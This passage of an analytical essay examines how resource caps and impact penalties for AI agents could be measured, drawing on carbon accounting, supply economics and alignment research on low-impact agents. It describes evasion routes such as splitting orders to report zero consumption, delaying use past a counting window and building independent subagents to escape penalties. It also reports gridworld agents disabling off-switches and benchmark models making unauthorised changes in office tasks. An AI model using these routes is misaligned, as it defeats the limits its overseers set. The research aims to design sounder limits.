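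With a supply elasticity of 1 and a demand elasticity of −0.5 (invented figures), output rises by $1/(1 + 0.5)$, or about 0.67 units, for each unit ordered. The order for 100 units then adds about 173 kWh instead of 260. With the 11 kWh that the agent and its subagents used, the total is about 184 kWh instead of 271.

The result depends heavily on supply elasticity, which usually grows with time. The forum post *Misapplied economics and overwrought estimates* explains that a change in demand can have one effect before producers have adjusted and another afterwards. For example, a printer is limited to its current presses this week but can buy more within a few years.

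| Supply elasticity | Extra output per unit bought | Energy the order adds (kWh) | Agent's total (kWh) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.29 | 74 | 85 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 173 | 184 |
| 10 | 0.95 | 248 | 259 |

All three totals are far above the agent's cap of 20 kWh, so the choice of elasticity doesn't change whether this order exceeds it. The choice would matter for a smaller order. With 9 kWh left, the agent could buy three units under the attributional count and five under the consequential count with a supply elasticity of 1.

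Using one factor for the whole supply chain is a simplification, because it assumes that if printers produce 67 more units, their suppliers produce everything those units need. But printers also compete with other customers for machinery and paper. If the factor of 0.67 applied again to every purchase along the chain, the order would add only about 155 kWh.

The calculation also ignores what the displaced customers do next. A shop that gives up on leaflets may spend the money on online advertising, which also uses electricity. In *Ethical consumerism*, Trammell works out how a small purchase affects the supply of every good in an economy, but doing that for a real order would require far more elasticities than anyone has measured.

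### Whether a single purchase changes anything

An elasticity describes how a market responds to a change in demand, but printers may not respond to one small order. Philosophers have debated this problem, mostly using the example of buying chicken. Peter Singer, Alastair Norcross and Shelly Kagan argued that a shopper should expect to make a difference even if most purchases change nothing. If every $n$th purchase causes a farm to raise another $n$ chickens, then one purchase has a $1/n$ chance of adding $n$ chickens, so its expected effect is one additional chicken.

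*The inefficacy objection to consequentialism* (Budolfson, 2018) shows that this reasoning isn't valid in general. In its example, Richard prints 20,000 paper T-shirts a month and always sells between 14,000 and 16,000. If he ever sold more than 18,000, he would print 25,000 the next month. A customer who knows this can be almost certain that buying one more shirt won't push sales past 18,000, so the purchase's expected effect on production is close to zero. Budolfson thinks real supply chains have enough waste and slack to put shoppers in a similar position.

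*Counting Your Chickens* (Isaacs, Lerner and Russell, 2022) accepts the T-shirt example but denies that the chicken market works like that. It cites an estimate that buying a million extra chickens would lead to about 760,000 more being raised, which makes the average expected effect 0.76 chickens per purchase. A shopper whose expected effect was near zero would have to be unusual. Spread across the United States, a million extra purchases in a week come to fewer than three per supermarket, so it would be strange if the others made any one purchase much more or less effective.

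They also argue that buying a chicken can still have an expected effect on production even if production changes only at a few thresholds, because shoppers don't know how near the market is to one. Suppose a shopper's estimate of yearly consumption follows a bell curve centered on 9.6 billion chickens, with a standard deviation of 10 million. On fairly weak further assumptions, the expected effect of buying one chicken is then at least 0.68 chickens.

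Slack in the supply chain doesn't necessarily support Budolfson's argument either. If a shop always orders a thousand more chickens than it expects to sell, its orders still rise and fall with its sales. And if information about sales often fails to reach the farm, this weakens the effect of a million purchases by the same proportion as the effect of one. *When is inefficacy objectionable* (2020) makes the related point that the strongest arguments against an individual bothering would also count against a group bothering.

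*Act Consequentialism and Inefficacy* (2016) concludes that a shopper probably makes no direct difference. Isaacs and colleagues can agree, because the shopper could still have a small chance of causing a large effect. Keeping a marginal poultry farm open one day longer, for example, can mean a day of suffering for 40,000 birds.

For large, anonymous markets, their case is stronger. An agent ordering from a local printer may be more like Richard's customer, since it can ask whether the press will run anyway. But a cap shouldn't let the agent count every small order as zero. An agent could split an order for 10,000 booklets into 1,000 orders, each too small to make a noticeable difference, and report no consumption. Counting the orders together prevents this.

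### Leakage, rebound and fixed totals

Markets can also undo savings through *leakage*, in which a reduction in one place causes an increase somewhere else. *Overlapping climate policies* (Ritz, 2024) gives the example of a country that closes coal plants and cuts its emissions by one tonne, but imports electricity whose production emits another tonne. Leakage is then 100%, and total emissions are unchanged.

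*Rebound* happens when greater efficiency leads people to use more. Suppose a new press cuts the electricity for a unit of printing from 2 kWh to 1 kWh. A customer who still buys 100 units saves 100 kWh. If the lower price leads the customer to buy 130 units, the saving is 70 kWh.

A fixed limit on the total can cancel a saving completely. In an emissions trading system, a government issues a fixed number of permits and polluters trade them. If a power company emits one tonne less, it can sell the spare permit to another polluter, which can then emit one tonne more. Economists call this the waterbed effect, and Perino, Ritz and van Benthem (2020) put it at 100% when the cap never changes. Under a simple carbon tax it is zero, because the tax sets no limit on the total.

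The European Union's emissions trading system used to have a fixed cap. Under a reform agreed in 2018, a reserve cancels some surplus permits from 2023 onwards. *Understanding overlapping policies* (2019) explains that the long-run cap therefore depends on what happens in the market. A saving can now lower total emissions, though by less than the amount saved.

If a share $L$ of a saving leaks to other polluters in the same system, and the waterbed effect cancels a share $W$ of what remains, the final reduction per tonne saved is

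$$(1 - L)(1 - W).$$

With $L = 0.4$ and $W = 0.5$, it is 0.3 tonnes.

The same thing can happen with computing. Suppose a company owns 1,000 processors and always has jobs waiting for them. An agent that takes 100 processors delays other jobs but barely changes the company's electricity use. Each agent's consequential count is therefore close to zero, even though together the agents use all the electricity. A cap on each agent's consequential count would limit almost nothing, but a cap on its attributional count would at least limit how many processors it could take from the others.

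### Corn ethanol and land on the other side of the world

Biofuels are probably the best test of how precisely induced consumption can be measured, because governments have had to quantify it. Ethanol from maize looks good in a narrow account, since maize takes up carbon dioxide as it grows. But when American farmers sell maize to ethanol producers, grain prices rise, and farmers elsewhere may clear forest or grassland to grow more, which releases carbon. This is called *indirect land-use change*.

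In *Use of U.S. Croplands for Biofuels Increases Greenhouse Gases* (2008), Searchinger, Heimlich and colleagues estimated these emissions with a model of world agriculture. They found that corn ethanol nearly doubles emissions over 30 years compared with petrol, instead of cutting them by 20%, and that the yearly savings would take 167 years to make up for the emissions from clearing land.

These figures are consistent. If petrol emits 100 units a year, ethanol without land-use change emits 80, or 20 fewer. That saving takes 167 years to offset the emissions from clearing land, so the clearing must have released about $167 \times 20 = 3{,}340$ units. Spread over 30 years, that is 111 units a year, which brings ethanol's annual emissions to $80 + 111 = 191$ units.

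Later estimates were mostly much lower. In 2010, Thomas Hertel and colleagues estimated about a quarter of the 2008 figure. California's fuel regulator used 30 grams of carbon dioxide per megajoule of fuel in 2009 and 19.8 in 2015, compared with 104 in the 2008 paper. The last column below shows the result of the calculation above using each estimate, with everything else unchanged.

| Estimate of land-use emissions | Grams per megajoule | Ethanol's emissions (petrol = 100) |
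|---|---|---|
| Not counted | 0 | 80 |
| Searchinger and colleagues, 2008 | 104 | 191 |
| California, 2009 | 30 | 112 |
| Hertel and colleagues, 2010 | 27 | 109 |
| California, 2015 | 19.8 | 101 |

So the estimates differ by a factor of five, and the lowest makes ethanol about as bad as petrol.

Much of the spread comes from assumptions about how people respond to higher grain prices. Farmers may grow more on land they already use, and people may eat less grain or meat. Ethanol plants also produce animal feed as a by-product, which replaces some of the maize. The kind of land farmers clear matters too, since a forest holds far more carbon than a pasture. Dumortier (2009) recalculated the 2008 result with a different model of emissions from land and added a second model of ethanol production. Satellites can show that somebody cleared a forest in Brazil, but not whether an ethanol plant in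 Iowa was the reason.

US federal programmes now differ on whether to count emissions from indirect land-use change. The clean fuel tax credit known as 45Z depends on a fuel's emissions rate, and the IRS's *Notice 2026-53* (2026) explains that this rate must exclude those emissions for fuel produced after 31 December 2025. The head of the ethanol trade group Growth Energy praised the removal of "flawed" penalties (DTN, 2026). The Renewable Fuel Standard, a separate federal programme, still counts emissions from indirect land-use change for corn ethanol (American AgCredit, 2025).

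Excluding the emissions makes the rule easier to apply, but it is equivalent to estimating them at zero, which is lower than any estimate in the table. A consequential count can show that an agent's effect is too large to ignore and still be too imprecise to determine whether the agent has exceeded its cap. A cap based on such a count would have to specify the model used to make the estimate as well as the numerical limit.

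### The consultation on electricity

Electricity should be an easier case, because grid operators record which power stations run and when. From October 2025 to January 2026, GHG Protocol asked for comments on a consequential method for electricity projects, such as a wind farm that a company helps finance. The proposed formula multiplies the amount of electricity by a *marginal emission rate*, which is the emissions per kilowatt-hour of the power stations that change their output in response.

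GHG Protocol's *Consequential Electricity Sector Emissions Impacts* (2026) summarises 185 responses, more than half of them from the United States. Of the 133 respondents who gave a view on the formula, 63% thought it wasn't appropriate. Many of them objected to the burden of collecting hourly data. Some objected that the formula counted only the emissions a project avoids, although the group that developed it had also wanted to count the emissions that electricity use causes. The result therefore isn't a rejection of consequential counting itself. An agent mostly uses electricity, so the emissions that matter for measuring it are the ones the formula leaves out.

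Respondents were also divided on the details:

- **Secondary effects**, such as emissions from building a plant or extracting its fuel: 52% wanted to count them and 48% didn't.
- **Timing of reports:** 79% preferred yearly reports to a single estimate for a project's whole life.
- **Finest time resolution for emission rates:** 38% chose a year, 37% an hour and 17% less than an hour.
- **Proof that a project wouldn't have happened anyway:** 64% would require a check that no law already demanded the project, and 49% a check that the company's support came before the decision to invest.

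A financial analysis could provide better evidence about whether a project needed the company's money, but only 17% would require one. It relies on confidential figures and assumptions that are easy to dispute. So the two most popular tests are the easiest to verify, but a project could pass both even if it would have gone ahead without the company.

People also disagree about how to combine short-run and long-run effects. When an agent uses 11 kWh this evening, an existing gas plant may burn more fuel. If agents use more electricity every evening for years, somebody may build a new power station. Suppose the gas plant emits 0.4 kg per kWh and the new station is a wind farm that emits almost nothing. The 11 kWh cause 4.4 kg of emissions if only the gas plant counts, almost none if only the wind farm counts, and about 2.2 kg if each gets half the weight. Of the respondents to that question,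 24% considered one half an appropriate default, while 45% approved of the weighting in GHG Protocol's existing guidelines.

GHG Protocol hasn't adopted a method yet. The responses go to a group that is writing a standard on the effects of companies' actions in all sectors. A GHG Protocol working draft, *Actions and Market Instruments Phase 1 White Paper* (2025), would keep those effects out of the ordinary emissions inventory and report them in one or more separate statements, much as Gillenwater has proposed. The inventory would remain attributional, and readers could see both kinds of figure without anyone adding them together.

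### How far into the future to count

A consequential count needs an end date, because the effects of an action can go on indefinitely, and the choice of date alone can change the result. The ethanol calculation used 30 years. If farmers went on growing maize for ethanol on the same land for 100 years, the 3,340 units from clearing would come to only 33 a year, and ethanol's total would be 113 instead of 191. Over 167 years ethanol would be level with petrol, and over 200 years it would be slightly better.

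Philosophers discuss a more general version of this problem. In *Consequentialism, Cluelessness, Clumsiness, and Counterfactuals*, Hájek notes that the consequences that matter to a consequentialist may extend to the end of history. He also questions whether there is always a fact about what would have happened if somebody had acted differently. If there isn't, a baseline might be impossible to know even in principle.

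A common reply is to use expected effects. *The Cluelessness Objection* distinguishes an action's visible consequences from those that nobody could foresee. If the unforeseeable ones are as likely to raise consumption as to lower it, they cancel out in expectation, and an account can leave them out. This helps with the remote possibility that a museum visitor's great-grandchild founds an airline, but not with foreseeable effects that continue for a long time.

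How much the end date matters depends on whether the effects fade. Suppose an agent's advertising campaign causes 100 kWh of extra consumption in its first year, and each later year's effect is $r$ times the one before. Over $n$ years the total is

$$100\,(1 + r + r^2 + \cdots + r^{n-1}) = 100 \cdot \frac{1 - r^n}{1 - r} \quad (r \ne 1).$$

If an agent's effect on consumption is 100 kWh in the first year and halves every year after that, the total never exceeds 200 kWh, and a ten-year count includes nearly all of it. If the effect instead grows by 5% a year, the total is about 1,260 kWh after ten years and 20,900 kWh after fifty, and it keeps rising without limit. An agent that starts a growing business could have an effect of this second kind.

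A cap could count only the resources consumed within a fixed period, such as ten years, which would make the count finite. But an agent trying to stay within its cap would then have a reason to favour plans that start consuming resources in year eleven.

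## Impact penalties and the agents an agent builds

Alignment researchers have also compared the world with and without an agent, but to limit change in general, not just consumption. They would reward an agent for its task and subtract an impact penalty for what it changes along the way. In the general form used by Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, the agent maximises

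$$U = u - \mu R,$$

where $u$ is its score for the task, $R$ measures how much it changes the world, and $\mu$ is a weight. The attraction is that nobody has to list every kind of harm in advance.

Such a penalty can work as a cap. Suppose $u$ lies between 0 and 1, and the agent can always do nothing, which gives $R = 0$. Any plan with $\mu R > 1$ scores below zero, which is worse than doing nothing, so the agent never chooses a plan with $R$ above $1/\mu$. If $R$ were measured in kilowatt-hours and $\mu$ were 0.05, the booklet agent would never plan to use more than 20 kWh. The argument depends on $u$ having an upper limit, which Armstrong and Levinstein ask for. An agent that earned a point per booklet with no maximum would accept any impact that came with enough booklets.

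Nobody knows the right value of $\mu$, though. Engineers could start with a very high one, at which the agent does nothing, and lower it in steps until the agent does something useful. Armstrong and Levinstein warn that the first step at which the agent acts at all might already be dangerous.

Defining $R$ is harder still. Arbital's *Low impact* points out that even a twitching thumb has an infinitesimal effect on atoms across the galaxy. If $R$ counted the things an action affects, every action would get the same maximum penalty, so the penalty would not change the agent's choice.

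### Three measures of change

Armstrong and Levinstein describe the world by its answers to a huge number of varied questions, such as the air pressure in Dhaka or the closing figures of the Shanghai stock exchange. They call this "twenty billion questions". Let $V_w$ be the list of answers in world $w$, let $X$ be the event that the agent gets switched on, and let $\neg X$ be the event that a fault keeps it off. Then

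$$R = \max_w \left| P(V_w \mid X) - P(V_w \mid \neg X) \right|.$$

The questions can include a whole county's electricity use, if the agent's share is too small to detect against normal variation, but not the agent's own use, because the answer would reveal whether the agent is on. The measure therefore leaves out small amounts of direct consumption on purpose. Suppose the only question is a county's daily use, rounded to the nearest 1,000 kWh, and that use follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10,000 kWh. The booklet agent's 11 kWh would change the probability of any answer by less than 0.003 percentage points. An agent that used 10,000 kWh would change the probability of at least one answer by about 2.2 points.

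Taking the maximum understates the agent's impact when there are many questions, because each complete list of answers is then very unlikely. If the world would otherwise end up in one of 1,000 equally likely states, and the agent moves it into one of 1,000 entirely different ones, the formula gives only 0.001. Adding up the differences would avoid this, and Armstrong and Levinstein allow for "softer" versions of the formula.

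Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, measured lost options instead. An agent that breaks a vase can no longer reach any state in which the vase is whole. They define how reachable state $y$ is from state $x$ as

$$\rho(x; y) = \max_\pi \, E\left[\gamma^{N_\pi(x;y)}\right],$$

where $N_\pi(x;y)$ is the number of steps the agent needs if it follows plan $\pi$, and $\gamma$ is a discount of at most 1. With $\gamma = 1$ and no chance events, $\rho$ is 1 if the agent can get to $y$ and 0 if it can't. *Relative reachability* is the average loss across all states, compared with a baseline state $s'$:

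$$d(s; s') = \frac{1}{|S|} \sum_{y \in S} \max\big(\rho(s'; y) - \rho(s; y),\, 0\big).$$

A simpler measure would depend only on whether the agent can still get back to the baseline. It would give the same penalty for breaking one vase as for breaking a hundred.

A tank that holds three litres of fuel and can't be refilled has four possible states, from three litres down to none. Under relative reachability, burning one litre carries a penalty of 1/4, because the agent can no longer reach one of the four states, and burning all three carries a penalty of 3/4. If the agent can refill the tank at a nearby pump, it can get back to every state, so the penalty is zero however much it burns. The measure would count replaceable fuel only if the description of a state included something like a running total of fuel burned, which can't go down.

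Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, replaced states with goals. Their method, *attainable utility preservation*, gives the agent a set of auxiliary reward functions $R_i$, which stand for goals it isn't pursuing. $Q_{R_i}(s,a)$ is the discounted total reward the agent could collect for goal $i$ if it took action $a$ in state $s$ and then did its best at that goal. With $\varnothing$ for doing nothing, the penalty is

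$$\text{Penalty}(s,a) = \sum_i \left| Q_{R_i}(s,a) - Q_{R_i}(s,\varnothing) \right|,$$

and the agent maximises

$$R(s,a) - \lambda\, \frac{\text{Penalty}(s,a)}{\sum_i Q_{R_i}(s,\varnothing)}.$$

Because of the absolute value, the penalty counts gains in ability as well as losses. Turner and colleagues included gains with shutdown in mind. An agent that avoids being switched off becomes better able to achieve almost any goal, and a penalty on losses alone wouldn't discourage that.

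### Compared with doing nothing

Each measure needs a baseline. Krakovna and colleagues tested three baselines in gridworlds, small boards where a simulated agent moves one square at a time. In one gridworld, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a hungry person. In another, the belt carries a vase that will break at the end, and the agent earns 50 points for taking it off the belt.

The simplest baseline is the *starting state*. At the start nobody has eaten the sushi, so the agent gets a penalty if the person eats it. Agents with relative reachability or attainable utility penalties learned to take the dish off the belt.

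The *inaction baseline* is the state the world would now be in if the agent had never done anything. The person would have eaten the sushi anyway, so the agent leaves the dish alone. But the vase would have broken. Once the agent has rescued it, the world differs from the baseline at every later step, and the agent goes on paying for having done its job. (It can stop paying by putting the vase back on the belt, which is a kind of offsetting.)

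Turner and colleagues introduced the *stepwise inaction baseline*, which compares taking the latest action with skipping only that action. The agent receives one penalty, when it lifts the vase, and none for standing still afterwards.

This baseline can miss delayed effects. If the agent puts a vase on the belt, the vase is still whole a moment later, and by the time it breaks, the breakage is part of the baseline. Both groups therefore simulated what would happen after each alternative if the agent then did nothing. Turner and colleagues looked nine steps ahead, while Krakovna and colleagues included all later steps but gave them decreasing weight. If the booklet agent signed a contract for a year of printing, a year-long simulation would count all the consumption on the day it signed. A week-long simulation would never count most of it, because after the signing the printing would happen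 whether or not the agent did anything more.

Doing nothing can also be a bad baseline. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an agent driving along a winding road. If it does nothing, the car crashes, so the agent gets no penalty for spilling coffee in the car.

Turner and colleagues ran five tests on several versions. The agent had to avoid pushing a crate into a corner, bumping into a person, disabling its off-switch, putting a rescued vase back on the belt, and blocking a pallet on its way to somebody.

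| Penalty | Crate | Person | Off-switch | Vase | Pallet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Relative reachability, inaction baseline | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Attainable utility, starting state | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| Attainable utility, inaction baseline | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| Attainable utility, stepwise, losses only | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |
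| Attainable utility, stepwise, gains and losses | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |

The auxiliary rewards were random, and in the crate test as few as five were enough. The table is better evidence about baselines than about measures, since Turner and colleagues expected that relative reachability would also pass every test if it used the stepwise baseline and counted gains. The planning agents in the table also had a perfect model of their world, and a version that learned without one failed the off-switch test.

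These were tiny worlds with five possible actions. Computing relative reachability exactly requires a value for every pair of states, which Krakovna and colleagues considered impractical for anything more complex than a gridworld.

### Holding a budget and using it

An agent that has a $10 million credit line and has spent $5 is well within a $10 cap on consumption, but it could still do a great deal by tomorrow. A penalty on power is meant to keep the agent from getting into that position. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) explains that acquiring money, energy or computing capacity can count as gaining power, although these resources may not help with every goal.

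Attainable utility comes closest of the three measures to registering what an agent holds. Suppose an agent has credits for 20 kWh, obtains credits for another 80, keeps them for a while, and then uses 80 on its task. There is one auxiliary goal, whose value is the number of kilowatt-hours the agent could still devote to it. Ignoring discounting and the scaling term, the penalties are:

| What the agent does | Energy used so far (kWh) | Penalty, stepwise baseline | Penalty, inaction baseline |
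|---|---|---|---|
| Obtains 80 kWh of credits | 0 | 80 | 80 |
| Holds them for one step | 0 | 0 | 80 |
| Uses 80 kWh | 80 | 80 | 0 |

Under the inaction baseline, the penalty applies while the agent holds the credits and disappears once it has used them, because the agent is then no more powerful than if it had done nothing. A cap on consumption gives the opposite result, because nothing counts toward it until the last row. The stepwise baseline penalizes the agent for obtaining the credits and for using them, but not for holding them.

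If the states record only the agent's credits, the relative reachability penalty with an inaction baseline is zero in every row, because the agent never has fewer options than if it had done nothing. If the penalty is based on the answers to twenty billion questions, it depends on whether 80 kWh is enough to noticeably change those answers.

An agent can also consume a lot without becoming more or less powerful. If it has an unlimited energy supply and leaves the heating on in an empty building, its ability to achieve other goals hardly changes, so an attainable utility penalty would be close to zero. Someone who wants to limit both power and consumption therefore needs two limits. The budget ledgers described earlier come fairly close to providing both limits for resources inside one computer system, because they can record what an agent has available separately from what it has used.

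### Whose ability counts

Measuring what an agent could do requires a rule about what belongs to the agent. Stuart Armstrong raised this problem in 2015 in *The subagent problem is really hard*, arguing that "subagent" is almost impossible to define. A corporation might be one, and so might an employee, or a thousand pieces of code that run on different computers and occasionally communicate.

A 2016 post, *Tackling the subagent problem*, tries to define a subagent by how it processes information. In its example, an agent about to be put to sleep sends a robot to fetch a paperclip from behind one of 100 doors, and opening one door seals the rest. After the agent falls asleep, somebody announces the right door. A robot that picks at random succeeds 1% of the time, while one that uses the announcement always succeeds. The difference in success rates gives some idea of how much the robot decides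 for itself. Armstrong still thought the definition would probably fail without something more.

In February 2020, Armstrong worked out how a subagent affects the three impact measures. The result is easiest to see with attainable utility. Suppose the auxiliary goal is to get a robot onto a red button, and each step of delay multiplies the reward by 0.9. An agent eight steps from the button has an attainable utility of $0.9^8 \approx 0.43$. Now suppose the agent has built a second robot one step from the button. The agent's attainable utility rises to 0.9 if the second robot obeys orders, because the agent could send it there at once, but stays at 0.43 if the second robot is independent.

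The penalty formula covers only what the agent itself could bring about. That includes what it could do through a subagent it commands, but not what an independent subagent could do, even if it is just as capable.

Armstrong's findings for the three measures were:

| Measure | Can the agent build a subagent without a penalty? | Does a subagent undermine the penalty, with an inaction baseline? | With a stepwise baseline? |
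|---|---|---|---|
| Twenty billion questions | Yes | No | Yes |
| Relative reachability | Yes | No | Yes |
| Attainable utility | Probably | Mostly | Yes |

Twenty billion questions still works under the inaction baseline because a changed answer counts no matter who changed it. Relative reachability does too, because it penalises the agent for losing options, and having an independent subagent doesn't restore them. For attainable utility, Armstrong wrote "mostly" because the subagent still can't change how far anyone achieves the auxiliary goals without affecting the penalty. The penalty then limits what the agent and subagent actually do, which is a weaker restriction than limiting what the agent could do.

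A more basic problem with the stepwise baseline is that it compares the agent's action with doing nothing, so when the agent does nothing, the penalty is zero whatever a subagent is doing at the time. Armstrong cautioned that these are general tendencies, since people can apply each measure in many ways.

An obvious repair is to add the subagent's abilities to the agent's, but that requires a way to identify subagents. Armstrong illustrates the difficulty by comparing a robot that only travels in a straight line to a boulder that the agent has set rolling. It makes no sense to ask what the boulder could achieve if it decided to turn south. But the robot can't turn south either, because its programming determines its path just as physics determines the boulder's.

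The boulder is less of a problem for a cap on consumption. If the robot uses 3 kWh, or the boulder destroys a shed that took 3,000 kWh to build, an accountant can count that energy without considering what else the robot or the boulder could have done. The accountant must still decide whether to attribute those kilowatt-hours to the agent.

The operational control test in carbon accounting also depends on command. Outsourcing lowers a company's own emissions, just as making a subagent independent lowers an agent's measured power. But outsourced emissions are still counted, under Scope 3, while attainable utility has no second category for abilities the agent has given away. Twenty billion questions avoids the issue by not attributing effects to a particular agent. A consequential account does the same, and both need an estimate of what would have happened otherwise.

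### Turner's replies

Alex Turner, the lead author of *Conservative Agency*, responded in 2020 with a different penalty. It measures the agent's ability to achieve its own goal instead of auxiliary ones. Turner reasoned that an agent seeks power in order to do better at its own goal, so if becoming better able to achieve that goal always costs it something, it has no reason to seek power. The new penalty is

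$$\lambda\, \frac{\max\big(E[V_R(s_a)] - E[V_R(s_\varnothing)],\, 0\big)}{V_R(s) - Q_R(s,\varnothing)}.$$

Here $V_R$ is the most reward the agent could collect for its own goal from a given state, and $s_a$ and $s_\varnothing$ are the next states if it acts or does nothing. The numerator counts only gains and leaves out the agent's immediate reward, so that the agent isn't penalized just for doing its job. The denominator is what the agent would lose by waiting one step.

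An auxiliary goal is only a stand-in for power, and an agent might become far better at its own goal while its measured ability at the auxiliary goal stays the same. The new penalty fixes this weakness by using the agent's own goal as the auxiliary goal.

It doesn't answer Armstrong's point, however, since $V_R$ is still what this agent could achieve. Armstrong replied that the penalty is still zero whenever the agent does nothing, and that the measure fails if an agent can restrict its own future actions, because doing so changes what counts as its ability. Turner basically agreed, and thought the problem's survival through every revision was some evidence that it was harder than the others, but not strong evidence that it was insoluble.

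In a discussion of Armstrong's result, one participant described a couple whose son breaks a vase. Whether the parents are responsible depends on the son's age and much else, and the participant suspected that a robust impact measure would need similarly detailed rules. In his other reply, Turner called responsibility "a red herring" in impact measurement. On this view, impact is a change in the ability to achieve goals, and there is no need to work out who caused which effect.

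That is a reasonable position if the aim is to stop one agent from becoming powerful and the measure captures all of its power. Armstrong's result suggests that the question of who is responsible still arises in another form, because somebody has to decide whose ability the measure should cover. The question is unavoidable for a resource cap, as in the example of the electricity for the printing press.

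One way to avoid having to decide whether a subagent is part of the agent is to measure other people's power. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) proposes an AI that tries to increase the total power of humans. If a subagent left people with fewer options, their power would fall, whether or not the subagent took orders from the agent. In the paper's analysis and a gridworld experiment, such an AI would tend to manage resources fairly and sustainably. But it might also manipulate what people believe, or sometimes refuse to be paused.

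*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proposes a design with five goals, one of which is low impact, measured by an extension of attainable utility preservation. A separate condition requires any subagents to obey shutdown commands, whether or not the impact measure detects them.

### Side effects of language-model agents

Turner has since added a warning to the 2020 work that it is a mistake to treat a reward function as an agent's goal. Reward changes a system during training, but the trained system doesn't necessarily pursue it. This matters for today's agents, which run on language models and generally don't calculate a penalised reward before each action.

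*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) keeps the summed penalty from attainable utility preservation but replaces the $Q$-values with scores from a group of overseers, which can be smaller models. An action gets a large penalty if the overseers score it very differently from a cautious alternative such as doing nothing. The weight on the penalty rises after a harmful action and falls after a harmless one, which keeps the long-run rate of harm close to a target that the user sets. In tests on programming tasks, weaker overseers constrained a stronger agent that was trying to misbehave. Whether such a penalty would include the work of subagents depends on whether the overseers take that work into account.

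Researchers can also estimate a language-model agent's influence directly. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (2025) does this from text records of an agent's runs, using empowerment, a measure of how strongly the agent's actions steer what happens next. Turner and colleagues had rejected an earlier version of this measure as too sensitive to how one describes the agent's actions.

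Most recent work on side effects tests agents or blocks particular actions. According to *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026), the POLAR system blocks tool calls whose effects are hard to reverse, an approach similar to relative reachability. A common standard for connecting agents to tools also lets suppliers label their tools as read-only or destructive, but these labels are only advisory.

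The October 2026 benchmark in *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) has no baseline at all. It has a list of permitted changes for each of 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. If $W$ is the set of changes the agent made and $A$ the set it was allowed to make, the side effects are

$$W \setminus A,$$

meaning everything in $W$ that isn't in $A$. When a user asks an agent to reply to a customer, for example, commenting on a linked internal ticket counts as a side effect. If a request is ambiguous, $A$ is empty, because the agent should ask before doing anything.

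Each of eleven models attempted every task once, and 15.2% of the 2,211 runs included an unauthorised change. The rate was 38.8% for ambiguous requests, although the instructions told the models to ask in such cases, and 8.4% for other requests. Rates for individual models ranged from 5.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 25.9% for Qwen 3.5 Plus. Newer models have since overtaken most of those tested. A model's success rate was a poor guide to how often it made unauthorised changes. DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4 both achieved the goal in about 88% of runs, but DeepSeek V3.2 made unauthorised changes in 23.9% of runs and GPT-5.4 in 7.5%.

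A list of permitted changes is much easier to check than any of the three impact measures, and two people who apply it to the same run will get the same answer. However, somebody has to write the list for each task, which impact penalties were meant to avoid. The count also covers only the agent's own tool calls. If an agent sends an email it shouldn't have, and a colleague cancels a meeting because of it, the benchmark counts the email but not the cancellation.

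## Double counting and shared causes

If an agent's account includes work that it passes to other agents, and those agents keep accounts too, the same kilowatt-hour can appear in several of them. Suppose agent A orders work from agent B, which orders work from agent C. A uses 2 kWh itself, B uses 5 and C uses 10. (The figures are invented.)

| Agent | Own use (kWh) | Used for what it ordered (kWh) | Its total (kWh) |
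|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 15 | 17 |
| B | 5 | 10 | 15 |
| C | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Sum | 17 | 25 | 42 |

The agents used 17 kWh, but their totals add up to 42 kWh because the sum includes A's own use once, B's twice and C's three times. The gap grows with the length of the chain. If $n$ agents in a chain each use 1 kWh, their totals add up to $n(n+1)/2$ kWh, so ten agents that use 10 kWh in all would report totals that add up to 55 kWh.

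All three accounts are correct. A's order took 17 kWh, and A can use that figure to decide whether the order is worth placing or whether another supplier would need less. Double counting becomes a problem when somebody adds the totals, trades on them, or compares them with a shared limit. If the three agents share a limit of 20 kWh, they are within it, but their totals add up to more than twice the limit.

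Counting the same *saving* several times is more dangerous, because it can raise consumption. Suppose C gets better equipment and uses 7 kWh instead of 10. All three totals fall by 3 kWh, so the recorded savings add up to 9 kWh. If each agent may sell its saving to a buyer who wants to exceed a cap, the buyers can use an extra 9 kWh, for a net increase of 6 kWh.

### The GHG Protocol and its critic

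Carbon accounts overlap in the same way. GHG Protocol's *Scope 3 Frequently Asked Questions* gives the example of a power station whose emissions count under Scope 1 for its owner, Scope 2 for the user of an electrical appliance, and Scope 3 for both the appliance's manufacturer and the shop that sold it. GHG Protocol considers this natural, since each party can reduce the emissions in a different way. The manufacturer can design a more efficient appliance, the shop can stock it, and the user can run it less.

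The GHG Protocol therefore warns against adding up companies' Scope 3 emissions to get a region's total. Companies that share a reduction should describe it as a joint achievement. If the reduction earns money or credits, they should agree by contract which of them owns it. Such a contract would stop A, B and C from selling 9 kWh of savings when they had saved only 3.

Gillenwater thinks the overlap does more harm than that. In GHG Management Institute's *Myth busting*, he disputes the common claim that Scope 3 accounts for most corporate emissions, typically put at 75%. Normally only one company reports a given tonne under Scope 1, but many report it under Scope 3, so comparing the two totals means little. In the chain above, ordered work makes up 60% of the reported kilowatt-hours, although agents directly consumed all 17. Scope 3 also mixes time periods. In the year it sells a car, a carmaker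 reports the emissions from all the fuel the car will burn over its life, but it reports its employees' commuting year by year.

He also argues that when everyone is responsible for everything, effectively nobody is responsible. That claim seems too strong for agents with individual caps. A has to keep its 17 kWh under its own limit whether or not B and C count some of the same electricity, so the overlap doesn't weaken A's reason to save electricity.

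Gillenwater (2023), in *What is Greenhouse Gas Accounting?*, argues that accounts can sum to a correct total only if each unit of emissions belongs to exactly one of them. He would require this within a chosen group, such as an industry, and not across all the world's companies. A company could still shift emissions to somebody outside the group, which Gillenwater considers unavoidable for any account that covers less than the whole Earth.

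### Making the accounts add up

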